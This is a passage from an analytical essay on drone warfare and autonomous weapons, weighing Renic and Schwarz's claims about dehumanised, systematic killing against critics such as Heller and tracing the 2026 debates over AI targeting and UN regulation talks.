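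The most obvious rival explanation is that policy, rather than the drone, dehumanises the killing. The Intercept's article opens by calling drones "a tool, not a policy", and the special operations forces it describes also carried out night raids. Analysts can reduce a man to a phone number whether the attack that follows is a drone strike or a raid. Renic and Schwarz themselves say that this kind of systematic killing isn't specific to any one technology, and they find it in the American body counts of the Vietnam war.

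The leaked slides also show that killing was slower in Yemen and Somalia than in Afghanistan and Iraq, partly because approval was harder to get and partly because drone bases were far away. The president took 58 days on average to approve a target, and in Somalia it took another 8.3 months on average to kill the person. This is awkward for the claim that one-sided safety weakens restraint, because killing should then have been quickest in Yemen and Somalia, where few Americans were at risk. Slow approval is compatible with a gardener's attitude, since officials can pass a man's file along without thinking about him, but it shows that rules can restrain killing even without shared danger.

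Secrecy could explain some of the worst practices. A military can more easily label unknown dead men as enemies when nobody outside can check who they were, whether they died in a drone strike or a secret raid.

Racial and religious hostility is harder to set aside. A language and culture analyst whom Edney-Browne calls Dauwood, the son of Pakistani immigrants, told her that drones may make killing easier but that dehumanisation "begins much, much earlier with U.S. culture". He had been hostile to Muslims himself until the Air Force had him learn Pashto and he began reading local news about the strikes. Edney-Browne thinks drones also contribute to dehumanisation, because constant surveillance encourages crews to treat ordinary Afghans as suspects. That is plausible, and some of her Afghan interviewees had changed their behaviour to avoid looking suspicious. But she does not compare drone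 crews with soldiers on foot patrol, who might have been just as distrustful.

Russia's war in Ukraine offers a rough comparison, under a different policy. *Killzone* (2025), by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, finds that Russian forces along the lower Dnipro increasingly use short-range drones for arbitrary violence or deliberate attacks on civilians. According to ZMINA's *The human safari*, the investigators interviewed 39 victims and witnesses. In the Nikopol district alone, attacks averaged 459 a month between September 2024 and March 2025. These drones are precise and easy to steer, so their operators could hold back, as the RAF crew did when the Reaper gave it a close enough view to call off its strike. The aircraft differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that orders and hostility matter a great deal, and that a clear view of a person doesn't protect him from someone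 who means to kill civilians.

Renic could reply that the drone made the policy possible, so the two aren't rival causes. Bachman and Holland count 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Bush and 563 under Obama, and they attribute the increase largely to the absence of risk to American lives. A commander who must send soldiers after a courier has to ask whether the courier is worth a soldier's life. With a drone he can skip that question, and he loses one reason to find out who the courier is. This is probably the best case for a causal link. It would also explain how officials who were always safe themselves could change once their soldiers were safe too. To test it, researchers would need to compare the files behind proposed raids with those behind proposed drone strikes, and most of those files are secret.

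## How the argument carries over to autonomous weapons and AI targeting

A drone crew can decline a shot, as the RAF crew over Afghanistan did. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody who can decline at the moment of attack. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of such a weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The paper's examples include swarms of armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. In some designs a person supervises the weapon and can stop it, while in others nobody takes part in the attack after launch.

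Renic and Schwarz wrote their article against the view, often put forward by defenders of these weapons, that a machine would fight more decently than a soldier because it doesn't get angry. They accept that enraged soldiers commit atrocities, but they point out that in some of the most destructive episodes in history, people also killed calmly, by category and procedure. A weapon's lack of emotion does not protect against that kind of killing.

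### Cold violence and fixed categories

Renic and Schwarz quote the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who thought "cold violence" should disturb people "far more than the beast of rage in man". Their own term is systematic killing, meaning killing organised by classification, routine and divided responsibility rather than driven by personal hatred. They object to violence in which calculating and classifying come before everything else, not to system as such. Armies need organisation, and the laws of war are fixed rules that hold whatever a soldier feels. Renic and Schwarz describe a spectrum but don't say where on it violence becomes objectionable.

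The first harm falls on the targets. Once an army has put someone in a category, it stops looking at the individual differences that might show killing him to be unjust. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives organised "like a sporting shoot", counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and uprooted civilians along with the guerrillas. The SS classified camp inmates by coloured triangles sewn to their uniforms. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and some soldiers saw anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. An American medic, Wayne Smith, called the result "a real incentivizing of death".

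Renic and Schwarz write that they "do not seek to draw moral equivalence" between the genocide of the Second World War and autonomous killing. They use the extreme cases to show a process that also operates in milder forms. Vietnam is probably the most useful comparison. No way of sorting the inmates of a Nazi camp could have made killing them just, but Vietnam had real enemy fighters, and the body count gave soldiers a reason to classify other people as fighters too.

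### What happens to the people who kill

The second harm is to the killers. In a 1973 article on mass violence, the psychologist Herbert Kelman argued that hostility contributed to such violence but was not its main cause. He discussed dehumanisation alongside two other processes.

In *authorisation*, someone with authority orders or tacitly approves the violence, and the person who carries it out does so "without really making a decision". *Routinisation* breaks the work into small tasks, so that moral questions rarely come up and people focus on the details of the job rather than its meaning. Kelman thought that *dehumanisation* damages the perpetrator as well as the victim, because someone who only obeys and follows routine stops acting on his own judgement.

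Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Authority now comes from the machine as well as from a superior officer. Operators rarely understand how the software reached its result, and people tend to trust automated advice too much (automation bias). The work is also more divided. Programmers set the parameters, a commander decides to deploy the weapon, and an operator may have seconds to call off an attack, so none of them clearly decides to kill a particular person.

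This part of the argument does not fit fully autonomous weapons very well. They have no operator whose judgement they could weaken, and the article has much less evidence about commanders and programmers. Kelman's processes seem to better describe software that proposes targets for people to approve.

Later the same month, in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) applied the three processes to a system of that sort, the Gospel, an AI system that the Israeli military was using to propose targets in Gaza. Officers and lawyers made the final decision, but Renic and Schwarz found little reassurance in this, because a person in the process helps only if he is committed to restraint and has the time and information to exercise it. They believed that Israel favoured the Gospel because it produced targets much faster than before, and wrote that "target expansion, not refinement, is the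 point and outcome of such systems."

Reporters have since published figures on how quickly people approve such targets. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, quotes the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, another Israeli targeting system. According to +972, staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising the bombing, just to make sure the target was male. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic cite a Bloomberg report that a user of Project Maven, an American programme, could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

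These figures are good evidence of routinisation, but they don't show how much of it the software caused, because Israel adopted the software alongside a permissive targeting policy, as the United States did with drones. Renic and Schwarz themselves say that Israel had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach. A military with such a policy might also have hurried through a list drawn up by human analysts, although the list would have been shorter.

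### What changed after the drone article

*Crimes of Dispassion* does not cite Renic's 2018 article, but it continues the article's argument. The paper's passage on American drones repeats the article's comparison of targets to weeds and pests, and elsewhere the paper refers to "pest control" models of killing. The idea of killing as the detached removal of threats is almost unchanged from the article.

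Shared danger, by contrast, plays hardly any part in the 2023 argument, though Renic's earlier work made much of the attacker's safety. Schwarz and Renic later wrote that few if any opponents of autonomous weapons think a killer must risk his own life for the killing to be legitimate, and they cite Renic's own book in a footnote to that sentence. Because the argument is now about classification and routine, Renic no longer has to explain some awkward cases, such as police officers who respect suspects without being in much danger from them.

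Image-recognition software classifies people in a new way. An analyst who calls a man a "selector" can still look at the screen and see a man. The software receives the picture as an array of numbers and returns a label with a percentage, and the weapon attacks when that percentage passes a threshold. In the 2018 argument, drones erode people's ability to recognise their targets as human, an ability that an autonomous weapon never had. The distress of drone crews, which was evidence against Renic's claim about drones, therefore has little bearing on autonomous weapons.

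But the gardener is a worse image for a machine than for a drone crew, because a gardener could care about the weeds and doesn't, whereas software, like a landmine, can't care about anything. If anyone dehumanises the target, it must be the people who decide to leave him to the machine. The other two additions, the harm to the killers' agency and the longer history of systematic killing, matter so much to the later argument because they connect the machine's lack of understanding to a fault in human beings.

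### A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time

An invented example helps to separate two complaints about these systems. Suppose 100 fighters live among 100,000 people, and a classifier correctly flags 99 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
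| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The classifier labels 99 per cent of the population correctly, but only about one in eleven of the people it flags is a fighter. Fighters are so rare that, even with a small error rate, it wrongly flags far more people than there are fighters. In a group of 100 fighters and 100 others, the same classifier would flag 99 fighters and one other person.

An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how common the targets are. Schwarz and Renic criticise Kevin Jon Heller, a defender of autonomous weapons, for relying on companies' claims of about 95 per cent accuracy. One of these claims came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. If 95 per cent accuracy meant that the classifier in the example missed 5 per cent of fighters and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else, it would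 flag 95 fighters and 4,995 other people. Someone who spent 20 seconds checking each name would have little chance of correcting those errors.

Even if better technology eliminated error and the classifier flagged only the 100 fighters, Renic and Schwarz would still object. They think the offence to human dignity lies in the process of targeting rather than in its physical effect, which is the same whoever or whatever chose the target. In their view, people should not be prey to a system that cannot weigh their moral worth. They also cite the lawyer Christof Heyns, who objected that a machine's target has no way, "futile or not", of appealing to his enemy's humanity.

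Renic and Schwarz explain this objection partly by saying that autonomous weapons can't recognise everything that makes a person liable to be killed. That is a prediction about accuracy, and a faultless classifier would refute it, since it would have to recognise which fighters had given up. The remaining claim is that a machine wrongs even a liable person by killing them, including when any human soldier would have done the same. Many people share that intuition, but the wrong still seems smaller than the death of a bystander, and a defender of autonomous weapons can reasonably ask how many bystanders' deaths we should accept to avoid it.

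Another difficulty with a faultless classifier is that somebody must first define "fighter". In Operation Haymaker, the American military recorded unidentified dead men as enemies. A classifier trained on such records could reproduce their labels perfectly and still pick out the wrong people. The dehumanisation would then lie in the labels, and testing the software against them would not reveal it.

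### The case for a machine without anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, wrote in 2013 that designers can build military robots without "emotions that cloud their judgment" or lead to anger and frustration. This argument is serious because soldiers sometimes shoot people out of fear or a desire for revenge, and a machine has neither motive. Renic and Schwarz concede that human soldiers constantly fall short of moral standards. They reply that a machine lacks the capacity to meet those standards, but that would be little comfort to the family of someone shot by a panicking soldier.

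Arkin's argument is less useful when the orders themselves are wrong. If a government orders its forces to treat every man in a district as hostile, a machine will carry out that order as it would any other. A soldier might refuse, although the history Renic and Schwarz recount doesn't suggest that armies can rely on this.

Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, made the fuller case in a 2023 article on how critics of autonomous weapons use the idea of "the human". He argued that the weapons don't decide anything, since they carry out targeting rules that people have programmed. He also reviewed the psychology of human judgement and concluded that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to obeying the law of war. He thought it absurd that objections based on duty or dignity would forbid autonomous weapons even if using them reduced civilian deaths.

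Schwarz and Renic reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They deny that critics of autonomous weapons think people behave well in war. They argue that the law of war assumes flawed human agents who can understand a killing and take responsibility for it, and that deciding to kill someone is different from programming a system whose particular targets nobody can foresee. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an imaginary machine, when actual systems learn from limited or unsuitable data and become unreliable as conditions change. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than people "an article of faith".

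Heller (2025) answered Schwarz and Renic with a dilemma in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. If they reject any comparison between machines and soldiers, they must oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons would spare civilians. If they instead expect the machines to do worse, they have made a prediction and should change their minds if it fails. Heller himself would allow a state to use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state proves that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks autonomous weapons may meet this test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting.

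The dilemma is a good one, and Schwarz and Renic's reply does move between the two positions. But they could take a third, based on the number of targets. Heller compares how well a soldier and a machine follow the law in a given situation, whereas the reports on the Gospel and Maven suggest that software also changes how many targets an army attacks. If human analysts pick 100 targets and get 10 per cent wrong, they list ten people by mistake. Software that is wrong half as often but picks 1,000 targets lists 50 by mistake. Heller does consider the speed and scale of AI targeting, but he treats the danger mainly as people trusting inaccurate recommendations. Since he cares about consequences, he should also count the number of attacks.

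Heller's argument about surrender is the most damaging to Renic's original position. He points out that the law mostly relies on visible signs, and a soldier has not surrendered until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. A machine might learn to recognise those signs. If it then held its fire every time, it would respect one of a combatant's most important rights without recognising anybody's humanity. Renic claimed in 2018 that restraint depended on such recognition, which may have been true of people but would not be true of such a machine.

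However, the people targeted by drones in Pakistan and Yemen seldom had a uniform to take off or an enemy present to surrender to. Heller accepts that some cases of civilians apparently taking part in fighting need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Such cases are common in campaigns against men without uniforms, so Heller's best argument is least applicable to the campaigns that most worry Renic.

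### Renic's writing in 2026

Renic's article of January 2026 is about leaders who are deciding whether to use force at all. Software might help them estimate the chance of victory or the risk that a limited strike will escalate, but he expects it to make them overconfident and to draw their attention to what they can measure. He suggests that, before the 2011 intervention in Libya, such a system would have correctly forecast a quick victory over Muammar Gaddafi, but leaders also needed to think about the political collapse that followed. He recommends leaving people time to deliberate and testing for where they lose meaningful control. He also fears that AI could turn operators into "morally and politically inert actioning devices". Here he is again concerned with harm to the killer's agency, and he says very little about the people killed.

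He then co-wrote three commentaries on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company whose model Claude the American military was using on classified systems. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use". In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), including Renic, called the company's ethical limits "quite minimal". The limits did not cover surveillance of other countries' citizens, and they might still permit AI targeting systems that keep a person involved. In *When AI meets the military*, Schwarz and Renic (2026) similarly criticised uses of AI that "severely limit opportunities for moral restraint".

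By the time of the third piece, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and OpenAI had announced its own agreement to supply the military. In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) noted that Anthropic's case rested mainly on the technology's unreliability, which leaves room to accept autonomous weapons once they work well enough. The same point applies to the faultless classifier, but Renic and his co-authors don't say that such a machine would dehumanise its targets. They say that people's moral agency is likely to shrink where AI has authority, which is close to Kelman's idea of authorisation. The argument about dehumanised targets appears in none of the three commentaries, but these are short pieces about a contract and the law, so its absence doesn't show that Renic has abandoned it.

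The commentary of March 2026 ended with a call for binding international rules, which governments did not agree to that year. By November, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had been used in some conflict zones but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots named Ukraine among the places where armies were deploying autonomous weapons, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). That month, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, held their review conference in Geneva. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because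 the conference works by consensus, any one of the three could have blocked an agreement. On 21 November the parties settled for two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.
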